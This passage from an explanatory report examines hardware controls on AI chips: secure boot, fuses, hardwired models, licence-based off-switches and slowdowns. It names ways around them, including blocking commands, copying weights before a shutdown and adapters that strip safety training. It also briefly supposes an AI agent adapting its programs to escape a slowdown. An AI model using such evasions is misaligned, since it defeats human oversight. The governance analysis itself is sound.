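None of these checks covers the weights or programs that the operator loads afterwards. A stolen language model would run just as well as a licensed one on a correctly started H100.

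Outsiders can confirm only part of this account. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100 by modifying Nvidia's open-source driver and recording its messages to the GPU. They found that the driver sends the signed images for the GSP at start-up and that the FSP validates them. This broadly matches the Linux account, except that in the Linux account the FMC checks the main firmware. But the GPU's firmware is closed, and Nvidia has documented little about the exact roles of its security processors. Nvidia has even given conflicting accounts, in its patents and in a conference talk, of which processor switches on the GPU's confidential mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's operator. An inspector who relied on secure boot would have to accept much of what Nvidia says about it without being able to check.

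The server supplies the GSP's images at every start, so whoever runs the server can choose any signed version the chip accepts, including older ones. Nvidia does not support downgrading the GPU-tray firmware to version 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its security features with version 1.8.0 or later. This may mean that the chip rejects the older firmware, or only that Nvidia will not help customers who install it.

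### Microcode and the Downfall repair

An AI server also has ordinary processors, which prepare data and start jobs on the GPUs. Their makers can repair some faults with new microcode. (Documents about Nvidia's GPUs also use the word "ucode", but for the firmware of the control processors.)

An ordinary processor carries out simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, directly in its circuits. For a complicated instruction, it reads a sequence of simpler steps from a read-only memory on the chip. To allow updates to these steps, designers add a small writable memory and a few registers that hold addresses. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it takes its next steps from the writable memory instead. The writable memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the server has to reload the update each time it starts.

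In August 2023 Daniel Moghimi, a researcher at Google, disclosed a flaw in several generations of Intel processors, which he called Downfall. The flaw was in how they handled the "gather" instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory. Memory is slow, so the processor carries on with later instructions before it has all the values. In the meantime, it could pass those instructions leftover data from another program, and an attacker could recover passwords and encryption keys from the traces they left. Intel's microcode update stops the processor from passing on the result of a gather too early.

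The repair slows some programs more than others. Suppose a program spends 10% of its time on gather instructions and the update makes them take four times as long. Its running time becomes 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3 times what it was, an increase of 30%. If gather instructions took up only 0.1% of the time, the increase would be 0.3%. Intel warned of a slowdown of up to 50% for some workloads, and tests by the Linux news site Phoronix soon after the disclosure found performance losses of up to 39%.

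The circuits that leaked the data are still in those processors, and the new microcode only keeps programs from using them in the way that caused the leak. An owner who would rather have the speed can turn this protection off with a configuration bit that comes with the update. A second bit locks the choice until the next reset.

A microcode update can also give software a new command. A processor records which way programs went at earlier branches and uses this record to guess what comes next. The 2018 updates for Spectre added a command that lets operating systems clear part of the record, which prevents one program from influencing the processor's guesses for another.

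### Settings that the designers left open

In the bottle camera, a sum of 32,760 + 10 wrapped round to −32,766 because the adder had only 16 bits. Many chips for signal processing and neural networks can instead use saturation, where the adder returns the largest number it can hold if a sum is too big. The designers build both behaviours into the chip, and a bit in a configuration register selects between them. With the bit at 0 the result is −32,766, and with the bit at 1 it is 32,767. The second answer is still 3 too low, but the camera would correctly report a crack. A technician could make this change instantly on a fixed-circuit chip, but only if the designers had included the option.

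Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have settings, called "knobs" in the Linux kernel documentation, that can be changed without new firmware. They control memory error correction, confidential mode and the links between GPUs, among other things. Each knob has an active value for the current session and a persistent value, which the GPU stores and applies at later starts. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the server can change the GPU's configuration, either from the operating system or through the management controller. Whoever runs the machine may therefore be able to change its settings, unlike its firmware, so a safety limit that depended on an ordinary knob would be easy to remove.

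*RISC-V and Machine Learning* (Keshri, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine learning on processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set, proposes adding more registers for adjusting a chip's settings after manufacture. One setting might control which data the chip keeps in its fast local memory. The survey estimates that these registers would add 2–5% to the chip's area, compared with 100% for full FPGA-style reconfiguration. On a chip of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large data-centre GPU, the registers would add 16 to 40 square millimetres, while full reconfiguration would add another 800. A setting would also change in nanoseconds, far faster than an FPGA can load a bitstream.

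The survey gives no measurement or source for either percentage. It cites HULK-V and CFU Playground as examples of adjustable hardware, but reports only their speed and energy results, not the area of their adjustable parts. The 100% figure looks much too low. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007), Kuon and Rose found that circuits built only from an FPGA's general-purpose logic took up about 35 times as much area as the same circuits on an ASIC. Ready-made multipliers and memories narrow the gap, but an estimate that the area only doubles would still be optimistic. The 2–5% figure is more believable because a few registers and selectors are small, though the added area must rise with the number of alternatives the designers include. Keshri and colleagues are surely right that settings take up less area than reconfigurable circuits, but their percentages are rules of thumb.

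### Intel On Demand

Intel tried to make a business of letting customers pay to switch on circuits already built into some of its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. The circuits did particular jobs, such as compressing or encrypting data. Intel first called this Software Defined Silicon and then Intel On Demand. Box (2022), in *[PATCH 0/3] Intel Software Defined Silicon*, submitted the driver for it to the Linux project.

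To unlock a feature, the customer's software stores a certificate containing a key in memory on the processor that keeps its contents without power. It then writes a file containing the permission for that feature. The processor's hardware uses the key to check that the permission is genuine and, if it is, changes the processor's configuration. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022) for the driver, the feature becomes fully active only after the customer switches the machine off and on again. The customer can also read a signed list of the licences on the processor. A later version of the driver added a signed record of how much the customer had used the paid features. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* connects this record with a plan to charge by consumption.

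Intel seems to have abandoned the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the software's public repository in November 2025, which ended open development. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* adds that Intel removed the scheme's web pages and that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not have it. Intel made no formal announcement, so its reasons can only be inferred. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* attributes the scheme's end to customers not wanting to pay again for circuits already in processors they had bought.

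These reports give no sign that the mechanism failed technically. A signed file could change what a processor could do years after it left the factory, and the change survived restarts. But the owner had to install the file, and lost only an optional feature by not doing so. The driver has commands for adding permissions but none for removing them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses offline licences, which would be far more intrusive because an AI chip would not work at all without one. If customers resented paying to unlock a compression circuit, they are unlikely to welcome such a licence.

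### Faults beyond the reach of an update

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The errors occurred because a table built into the division circuit lacked a few entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium returned 1.33374. Intel had no way to update the processor's microcode, so it offered to replace the chips and set aside $475 million to do so. Software companies could avoid the fault by testing for divisors that might trigger it and rescaling the numbers, which took extra time. Intel's next design, the Pentium Pro, had updatable microcode.

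A similar fault in a GPU's matrix multipliers would be more serious. No firmware update could correct the multipliers themselves. Programmers could move the affected calculations to the GPU's slower general-purpose arithmetic units, but the matrix multipliers provide most of the speed people buy these chips for.

The boot ROM is also made unalterable at the factory, because every later check depends on it. In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch console. The flaw let anyone with a cable and physical access to the console run unsigned code before the later checks began. Nintendo could fix it in new consoles, but not in the millions it had already sold. A similar flaw in the boot ROM of an H100's FSP would remain for the life of the GPU.

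An update also cannot add a circuit that the designers left out. For example, if an accelerator has no tamper-resistant meter to count its operations, new firmware cannot add one, though it might estimate the count from other signals, such as power use or job length.

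## Can hardware freeze a model or a limit in place?

Hardware can freeze a model's weights, a circuit, or a rule such as a speed limit, and freezing one does not necessarily freeze the others. A GPU's circuits never change, but its owner can load a different model every day. In 2022, after new US export rules restricted sales of the A100 GPU to China, Nvidia released the A800 for Chinese customers. It exchanges data with other GPUs at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. Nvidia told Reuters that customers could not program the chip to exceed the limit. The A800's limit was therefore frozen, but its owners could run any model that fitted on it.

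### Fuses, ports and version counters

The usual way to freeze a setting is to blow a fuse. One common type is a very thin strip of metal or silicon. A strong current displaces some of its atoms and permanently raises its resistance, which the chip reads as a 1. Another type, the antifuse, is a thin layer of insulator that conducts after a high voltage punctures it.

A fuse can go from 0 to 1 but not back, so whether it protects a limit depends on how the designers encode that limit. Suppose four fuses store a chip's maximum clock speed in hundreds of megahertz, and the factory sets them to 1000, which is binary for 8, or 800 MHz. An owner who found a way to blow the next fuse would change the number to 1100, or 12, and raise the limit to 1,200 MHz. If each blown fuse instead lowered the maximum by 100 MHz, blowing more fuses would only slow the chip down. The designers could also add a lock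 fuse, which disables the circuit that blows the others.

Fuses can also close the ports through which people reprogram a chip. On many processors and FPGAs, a fuse can disconnect the JTAG test port or make the chip accept only signed files. But the maker's own engineers can then no longer use the port to find out why a returned unit failed.

Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so an attacker may be able to reinstall a release with a known flaw. A version counter prevents this. When the chip installs release 6, it blows the sixth in a row of fuses, and its start-up code then rejects any release numbered below 6. A row of 32 fuses allows 32 such steps. The Nintendo Switch has such a counter, but people can skip the check by exploiting a flaw in its boot ROM.

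To freeze an ordinary FPGA, engineers must fix which bitstream it loads each time it starts. They could blow the fuse that requires a signature, sign a single bitstream and destroy the private key. Outsiders would then have to trust that no copy of the key survived. They would not need that trust if the chip's fuses held the fingerprint of the permitted bitstream instead of the fingerprint of a key.

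One-time-programmable FPGAs don't need to load a bitstream. Their wires meet at antifuses, and engineers program the chip by puncturing the antifuses where they want a connection. The circuit survives power cuts, and radiation does not easily undo the connections, so spacecraft have carried such chips for decades. If the bottle camera had used one, the engineers who found the narrow adder would have had to replace the chip in every camera to fix it. These FPGAs are far too small for a language model, but they could hold simple guard logic.

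### A model built into the wiring

Chipmakers freeze a whole language model by building its weights into the chip during manufacture. They form the transistors first and then add layers of metal wiring on top. Each layer needs at least one photomask, which is a stencil for its pattern. A full set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars. If the weights affect only a few of the wiring layers, chips for different models can share all the other masks.

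*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to freeze a model in hardware. The design holds gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights of 4 bits each. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, so each neuron's circuit has a region for each value. A wire carries each input to the region for its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by the weight once.

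Suppose a neuron has inputs 3, 4 and 2, with weights 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The inputs 3 and 2 go to the region for 0.5, which returns 2.5, and the 4 goes to the region for −0.5, which returns −2. The neuron's sum is 0.5. To change the third weight to −0.5, the manufacturer would have to run the third input's wire to the other region. The regions would then return 1.5 and −3, for a sum of −1.5. A well-equipped laboratory can reroute a few wires on a finished chip with an ion beam, but retraining a model may change billions of weights.

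Liu and colleagues completed a layout but did not build the chip. Taalas has built such a chip, the HC1, which holds Llama 3.1 8B. According to heise online, TSMC makes it on a 6 nm process, with about 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area chipmaking machines can print in one piece. That is fewer than seven transistors for each of the model's 8 billion weights. The analyst firm Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* says the weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the manufacturer sets with a photomask.

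Taalas claims that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a single user. An Nvidia H200 produces about 230 with the same model, according to Nvidia. Taalas's public chatbot reached almost 16,000 when heise online tried it. Taalas also claims that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems and uses a tenth of the power, but it gave no independent measurements to support this.

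### What it costs to change the model

Changing the HC1's base model requires making new chips. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, and that Taalas needs about two months for a new design. A custom chip normally takes years, but the two-month figure is Taalas's own and doesn't include replacing the chips customers already have. The HC1's base model, Llama 3.1, was more than a year and a half old when the chip appeared in February 2026.

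The best figures for larger models are Liu and colleagues' estimates. Their gpt-oss design needs 16 different chips, which share 60 of their 70 mask layers. They estimate that it would cost $184 million initially and $44.3 million for each later set of weights, provided the model's structure stays the same. They also estimate initial costs of $38 million for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and $462 million for Kimi K2 with a trillion. The Llama 3 estimate is not far from the $30 million that Bajic says Taalas spent on its first product.

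Liu and colleagues argue that their system would still be cheaper than GPUs, at about $275 million over three years with two updates, compared with $530 million for a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Their comparison is probably too favorable to the hardwired design. They assume an H100 produces 45 tokens per second, which looks more like the speed for one user than the total for a GPU serving many at once, while their own system's 250,000 tokens per second assumes up to 216 conversations in parallel. Whichever system is cheaper overall, installing new weights on a GPU cluster costs almost nothing.

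Freezing the weights makes the circuits smaller, as it did for the two-input neuron compiled into an FPGA. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, calculated that a fixed-weight unit could need about a fifth as many logic gates, but a prototype on an FPGA reduced the circuitry by a factor of 1.8. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that programmable weights would need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as hardwired ones. That estimate is for experimental circuits that work only at very low temperatures, so the ratio may be quite different on ordinary chips.

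*Exstill* (2026) presents a rival design that fixes a model's architecture, meaning the sequence and size of its calculations, in the silicon but lets the owner load the weights. Its designers argue that small models change every few months while the jobs people use them for stay the same, so a chip tied to one set of weights soon becomes obsolete. A chip like this would limit the model's size but not its behaviour, because the owner could load a harmful model with the same architecture as easily as a harmless one.

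AMD evidently expects a market for fully hardwired models. On 6 August 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Taalas, and said it would add the company's technology to its plans for future accelerators and build systems that combine it with AMD's Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). According to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD already made FPGAs, the most changeable kind of AI hardware, and now also owns the least changeable kind. It hasn't disclosed which accelerators will use Taalas's technology or when they will go on sale (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*).

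### How adapters change a frozen model

The HC1 is only partly frozen. Bajic calls it "largely hard-wired" but says users can still set the size of the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once. They can also load low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of added weights trained for a particular job.

A layer of a model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. With an adapter, it calculates

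y = Wx + B(Ax)

where A reduces the input to a few numbers and B expands them to full length again. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter that reduces the input to 16 numbers needs 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many.

Those few weights can change the answers. Suppose the two-input neuron from the first section has frozen weights of 0.5 and −0.5. With inputs 3 and 4, the sum is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so the neuron is silent. If an adapter effectively adds 0.2 to the first weight, it contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The sum becomes 0.1 and the neuron passes on a signal, even though the wiring is unchanged.

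Adapters can also remove a model's safety training. For *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 training adapters for an earlier Llama model, which then almost never refused harmful requests. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are public, so someone could train a similar adapter on an ordinary GPU and try to load it into an HC1, though the chip's coarser weights might make the adapter less effective. *AI baked into silicon*, an essay on hardwired models, argues that this kind of tampering would be harder than altering a downloaded model but possible for someone with resources, and predicts that any method that worked would spread. The risk depends largely on whether the chip checks an adapter's signature before accepting it, which Bajic's announcement does not mention.

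Other designs also leave room for adapters. *ROMA* (2025) proposes an accelerator for personal devices that keeps the base model in read-only memory and the adapters in rewritable memory beside it. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores two weights in each transistor of a read-only memory, limits each weight to −1, 0 or 1, and adds adapters so that the same chip can do different jobs. Liu and colleagues list adapters as future work. To freeze a model completely, a designer would have to leave out adapters, which make these chips easier to sell.

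Even without adapters, a frozen model responds differently to different prompts, and its operator can change the instructions that precede each conversation. In Li's design, an ordinary computer beside the chip stores the conversation and uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. The computer's owner could change how it chooses tokens, or remove a filter on the answers, without altering the chip.

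### Advantages and dangers of a permanent model

The main advantage of a fully hardwired model is that nobody can secretly retrain it. An inspector could give the chip a set of test questions and compare its answers with those of a reference copy. If the answers matched, the inspector would have good reason to think that the same weights would still be on the chip a year later, and on every other chip made from the same masks. On a GPU, the operator could load different weights as soon as the inspector left.

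A hardwired model is also harder to steal than one stored as a file. Li's *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie weights to hardware. A company can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, make them depend on one chip's physical quirks so that they work only on that chip, or build them permanently into the transistors. Li calls the third the most radical and estimates that it would raise the cost of extracting a model from about $2,000, for copying it out of a device's memory, to more than $50,000, for equipment to take a chip apart and read its wiring. Li acknowledges that a chip could still leak information through side channels, such as its power consumption.

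An attacker has to pay the $50,000 only once, because the extracted weights are an ordinary file that anyone can copy. A rival company or a government would gladly pay that for a leading model. An open model such as Llama 3.1 8B has no secret weights to protect, since anyone can download them. But the chips themselves are hard to copy, which limits how widely people can use them. *AI baked into silicon* points out that each additional user of a hardwired model needs a physical chip. The essay suggests that a country could export a million chips with a model for public services, and that the buyer could not use them to run a military model.

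A hardwired model's faults are also permanent. If users find a prompt that gets past the model's safety training, it will probably work on every chip with that model for as long as the chips last. *AI baked into silicon* compares hardwired chips to models that anyone can download, because in both cases the maker cannot see how people use them, withdraw permission or send a correction. It concludes that developers must test a model thoroughly before manufacture, but notes that current testing methods are far from complete.

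The only remedy for a serious fault in a fully frozen model is to withdraw the chip or stop using it. If the chips are in the company's own data centre, as with the service that Taalas launched, staff can easily disconnect them the same day. If the company has sold a million chips inside toys and hearing aids, it depends on the owners to send them back. The risk is smaller if the model is weak, and *AI baked into silicon* predicts that the cheapest and most common chips will hold the least capable models. But it also warns that someone could buy a few thousand of these chips to produce disinformation.

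### Why a way to repair weakens a freeze

Suppose a company has sold 100,000 bedside devices with a hardwired model that answers questions about medicines. A nurse discovers that the model gives the adult dose when asked about a children's painkiller by brand name. If the model is fully frozen, the company has to recall the devices, but if the chips accept signed adapters, its engineers can train one that corrects the dose and send it out within days.

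An adapter that made the model recommend an overdose would have the same format and size as the repair. If someone stole the signing key, or an employee misused it, the chips would load the harmful adapter because its signature would be valid. Checking what an adapter does would require testing the model's answers to a huge range of questions, which a small circuit on the chip cannot do. The company can make the channel harder to misuse, but it can't limit it to repairs.

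A version counter might make things worse. If the repair is release 8, an attacker with the key could sign a harmful adapter as release 9, and the chips would then reject the repair. If the attacker used the highest number the counter could hold, the company could never install another repair.

Alternatively, the company could accept adapters for the first year and then blow a fuse that closes the channel. The company could fix the faults users found early on, and nobody could alter the model through adapters afterwards. But if doctors changed the recommended dose in the third year, the devices would go on giving the old one.

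A speed limit is easier to leave partly adjustable than a model's weights, because a lower limit is always stricter. If each blown fuse takes 100 MHz off the maximum, an authority can tighten the limit after the sale, and nobody can use the same fuses to loosen it. An intruder could still make the chips extremely slow, and the authority could not reverse a mistake. A model's weights have no direction that is always stricter, because raising a weight by 0.2 might make the model more careful about one question and less careful about another.

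## Can hardware shut an AI system down or slow it?

A chipmaker could build in a command that turns its chips off remotely, but an owner could keep them running by blocking the command. Unplugging the network cable would block a command sent over the internet, and a metal enclosure would block one sent by radio. If thieves have moved the chips, the maker may not know where to send the command. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a paper by James Petrie, therefore proposes a dead-man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Blocking messages to such a chip would make it stop sooner.

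### The licence cycle

In Petrie's design, the permission is a signed licence that adds to an allowance, a number stored on the chip:

1. When the power comes on, the allowance is zero and the chip can't do useful work.
2. The chip generates a random number of 128 bits, the nonce, and gives it to the owner, who sends it to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that nonce and returns it.
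4. The chip checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and checks that the licence is for the nonce it issued. If so, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the chip stops working until it receives another licence.

The messages can travel by any route, including a memory stick carried by hand, so the cycle also works for chips that are never online. The nonce keeps the owner from using a licence twice. Even after trillions of licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is less than one in a trillion trillion.

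### A lost connection

Suppose a chip's clock ticks 1.5 billion times a second and each tick costs one unit of allowance. A day's work then costs about 130 trillion units. The time left before the chip stops is

t = A / r

where A is the remaining allowance and r is the number of units the chip spends per second.

At noon on Monday, the owner installs a licence for 130 trillion units. At 6 p.m. a digger cuts the data centre's only network cable. The chip has 97.5 trillion units left, which will last 65,000 seconds, or about 18 hours, at 1.5 billion units a second. If engineers repair the cable by noon on Tuesday, the users notice nothing. If the repair takes until noon on Thursday, the chip stands idle for two days, although the authority never meant to stop it. If the chip lost power on Monday night, its allowance would return to zero, and it could not start again until someone brought it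 a new licence.

A licence for a week's work would have covered the whole repair. But if the authority decided on Monday afternoon to stop the chip, it would have to wait until the following Monday. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups.

An allowance counted in clock ticks runs down even when the chip is idle. If the chip counts operations instead, the owner could leave it switched on but idle, then use a day's worth of operations weeks after the authority had stopped issuing licences.

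### Firmware licences and embedded blocks

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had already proposed a simpler version that needs no new circuits. It puts the licence check in the firmware, so a chipmaker could add it to chips it has already sold. His example licence is a small file that allows one chip 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last nearly eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The firmware checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity number and the licence's serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used. It then records the serial number and starts counting down the cycles.

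Because these licences do not depend on a nonce, a regulator can conveniently issue several in advance, but an owner who saved eight of them could keep a chip running for two months after the regulator stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for a signed report from the chip, showing that it has used its earlier licences, before they issue new ones. An owner can't stockpile licences that depend on a nonce, because the regulator cannot sign a licence for a number that the chip has not yet generated.

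The firmware version also needs secure memory to record used licences. Petrie proposes using spare fuses, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds left. If a chip has 100 and uses one per licence, it can accept a new licence only about every 18 days over five years, so the authority might have to wait that long for the chip to stop. Daily licences would need more than 1,800 fuses. A chip without enough secure memory could instead send the regulator a random number each time it starts, as in the later design.

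In 2024, Petrie estimated that a basic prototype would take about three months and that chipmakers could install the system on existing chips within a year. From public documents, he judged that Nvidia's H100 probably had the necessary security features, though he could not tell how much secure memory was free. The main weakness is that the whole check is in one place, so an attacker who gets past it has full use of the chip.

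The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) repeats the check in thousands of places. Each "security block" is a small circuit that has its own nonce and allowance and performs a simple task the chip needs. For example, a block might send data left if the first bit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the block's allowance runs out, it stops passing data on, and any calculation that depends on those data fails. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

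Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The embedded off-switch exists only as a design, and the 0.5% figure doesn't reflect all the difficulties. Engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the circuits around them, and a faulty block could stop a chip with a valid licence. If one block in a million failed each year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would develop such a fault annually.

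Another problem is that the blocks' nonces could be used to leak secrets. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces for each renewal, although 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kilobytes. Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a company that keeps its data centre offline to protect its secrets would have to trust that the nonces did not contain any.

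### What a slower chip can still do

A chip could slow down instead of stopping completely when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a proposal from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a three-month training run would take 25 years, but the owner could presumably still save files and install a new licence.

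The remaining 1% is more useful for running a small model. An Nvidia H200 running Llama 3.1 8B for one user would slow from about 230 tokens per second to 2.3, or roughly 100 words a minute, which is faster than most people type. That is enough for one person to write phishing emails with the model, but not for a company to serve thousands of customers.

Ma and Forzani looked for limits that would slow a language model without doing much harm to the chip's other jobs. Their study, published in July 2026, simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU with limits on the memory that feeds its arithmetic units. The main memory holds the weights but is slow, so a faster memory called the cache keeps copies of data the chip will soon need again. Each of the GPU's cores, the groups of circuits that do the arithmetic, also has its own small memory. The study reduced these resources step by step to one eighth of normal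 and measured how fast the simulated chip did the multiplications that take up most of a language model's time.

| Limit at its strictest | Speed lost when reading a prompt | Speed lost when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Cache cut to one eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Cache sends replies at one eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
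| Cores can reach one eighth as many sections of their own memory at once | 63% | 17% |

Reading and generating respond to different limits because a model can read a whole prompt at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time. In the main tests, the chip read 4,096 prompt tokens at once. When generating, it worked on 128 conversations at once, producing one token at a time for each. It therefore used each weight it fetched for 4,096 tokens when reading but only 128 when generating, so generating involved 32 times less arithmetic per weight.

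Suppose a batch of weights takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive, and the arithmetic on it takes 1,000 nanoseconds when the model is reading a prompt and about 30 when it is generating text. The chip fetches the next batch while it works on the current one, so each step takes as long as the slower of the two tasks. If the weights instead take 800 nanoseconds to arrive, reading still takes 1,000 nanoseconds per step, but generating goes from 100 to 800 because the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for weights.

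A smaller cache has the opposite effect, slowing the reading of prompts but barely affecting text generation. When the chip reads a prompt, its cores reuse the same data many times, and if the cache can't hold that data, the chip has to keep fetching it from main memory. Text generation keeps much less data in the cache. For one set of multiplications, Ma and Forzani found that the crossover came when the chip was handling between 512 and 1,024 tokens at once. An authority that wanted to slow both prompt reading and text generation would need to apply two limits.

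The added circuits are small. They store their settings in flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit. According to the study, each limit needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, though its detailed figures for two of the limits are slightly higher, at 10,400 and 10,680. The limit on cache size needs 5,120, and the limit on the cores' own memory needs none.

The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which Ma and Forzani measured only for prompt reading. The limit on cache size was the slowest to take full effect, because data already in the closed parts of the cache remained usable until other data replaced them. At the A100's 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. (The study puts it at about 50 milliseconds, which must be a slip.)

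Ma and Forzani also ran six other kinds of program, including scientific calculations and graphics. The limits slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model, except for one scientific program that relied heavily on the cores' own memory. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly every program.

An 80% loss of speed makes a task take five times as long. That might give investigators time to find out what an AI agent is doing, but an operator with spare chips could make up much of the loss. Five slowed chips together would produce as much text as one normal chip, although each answer would take longer. The AI agent might also try to rewrite its own programs to suit the reduced memory. Ma and Forzani expect little gain from this, because the programs they tested already adapt well to the resources available. The agent could switch to a smaller model, but they count that as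 a success.

All this assumes that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even with physical access. Something must also trigger the limits. A detector on the chip could recognise dangerous behaviour, but nobody yet knows how to build a reliable one. The alternative is a signed command from outside. The signature prevents forgery, but an owner can still block the command as easily as an off command. To slow a chip in hostile hands, designers would have to make it run slowly unless it has a current licence. RAND's 1% proposal already works this way.

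### Clearing an FPGA

An FPGA is easier to stop because it does nothing until it has loaded a bitstream. On most FPGAs, a signal on one pin erases the configuration memory in a fraction of a second, along with the circuits that ran the neural network. Cutting the power has the same effect. To keep the network from running again, someone must also withhold the bitstream at the next start.

If an outside processor normally sends the bitstream to the chip, that processor can withhold it. If the chip reads the bitstream from flash memory, someone has to erase the flash, including any safe fallback image. Another method is to encrypt the bitstream and erase the key from the chip's battery-powered memory. The circuit already running would carry on, but the chip could not load it again after the next power cut.

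These steps all require access to the board or to a processor that controls it. An FPGA controlled by someone hostile therefore needs a dead-man's switch as much as a GPU does. Engineers could add one in the part of the design that stays fixed during partial reconfiguration. When the allowance reached zero, the switch would load an empty design into the region that held the neural network. The bottle camera would lose its crack detector but keep its connection to the factory network, so it could still report why it had stopped. But an owner who could load any bitstream could replace the whole design, including the switch.

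### Copies of the model

Halting a chip does not affect copies of the model elsewhere. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second can copy Llama 3.1 8B, stored at 4 bits per weight, in a little over three seconds. A model with a trillion weights, stored the same way, would take less than seven minutes. If the authority stops issuing daily licences just after a renewal, the operator has nearly 24 hours to send the weights to chips that need no licence, which is long enough to copy the larger model more than 200 times.

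The copies still need hardware to run on. The small model fits on a good home computer. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so holding it in memory takes at least seven H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Running it for many users takes far more. A shutdown switch in nearly all the suitable chips could therefore keep a very large model from serving millions of people, but replacing the chips already in use would take years.

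*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" aimed mainly at training, before there is a finished model to copy. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, so even a chip licence that expires after a week could interrupt it. However, developers save the partly trained weights at regular intervals and could resume training on chips that lack the pause button. If the rule limits how much work each chip may do, they could also spread the training across more chips to keep each one under its limit.

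Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a separate mechanism, called model locking, to keep finished weights from running on unapproved chips. The chips would encrypt the weights during training, and only approved chips could decrypt and run them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that this needs one to five years of research. Model locking would not stop the original developer from misusing the model on approved chips, and it would not restrict models that anyone can already download.

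Shutting down a chip comes closest to shutting down the model when the model is hardwired into the chip. If a company built secret weights into its chips and kept no other working copy, stopping every chip would stop the model. In practice, the company would still have the file it used to make the chips.

### Who decides when to stop

The designs leave open who should decide. Petrie does not name a regulator in his 2024 paper, but thinks chipmakers should not decide, because they might fear bad publicity from refusing a customer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests domestic regulators or countries that have signed an agreement, but treats the choice as outside its scope. Ma and Forzani leave detecting dangerous behaviour to other researchers.

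Licence approval would have to be automatic most of the time. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives an example in which a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and every block needs two licences a day, for a total of 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can sign that many, but officials could not examine each one. The system would renew everyone's licences until someone noticed a problem and stopped the renewals.

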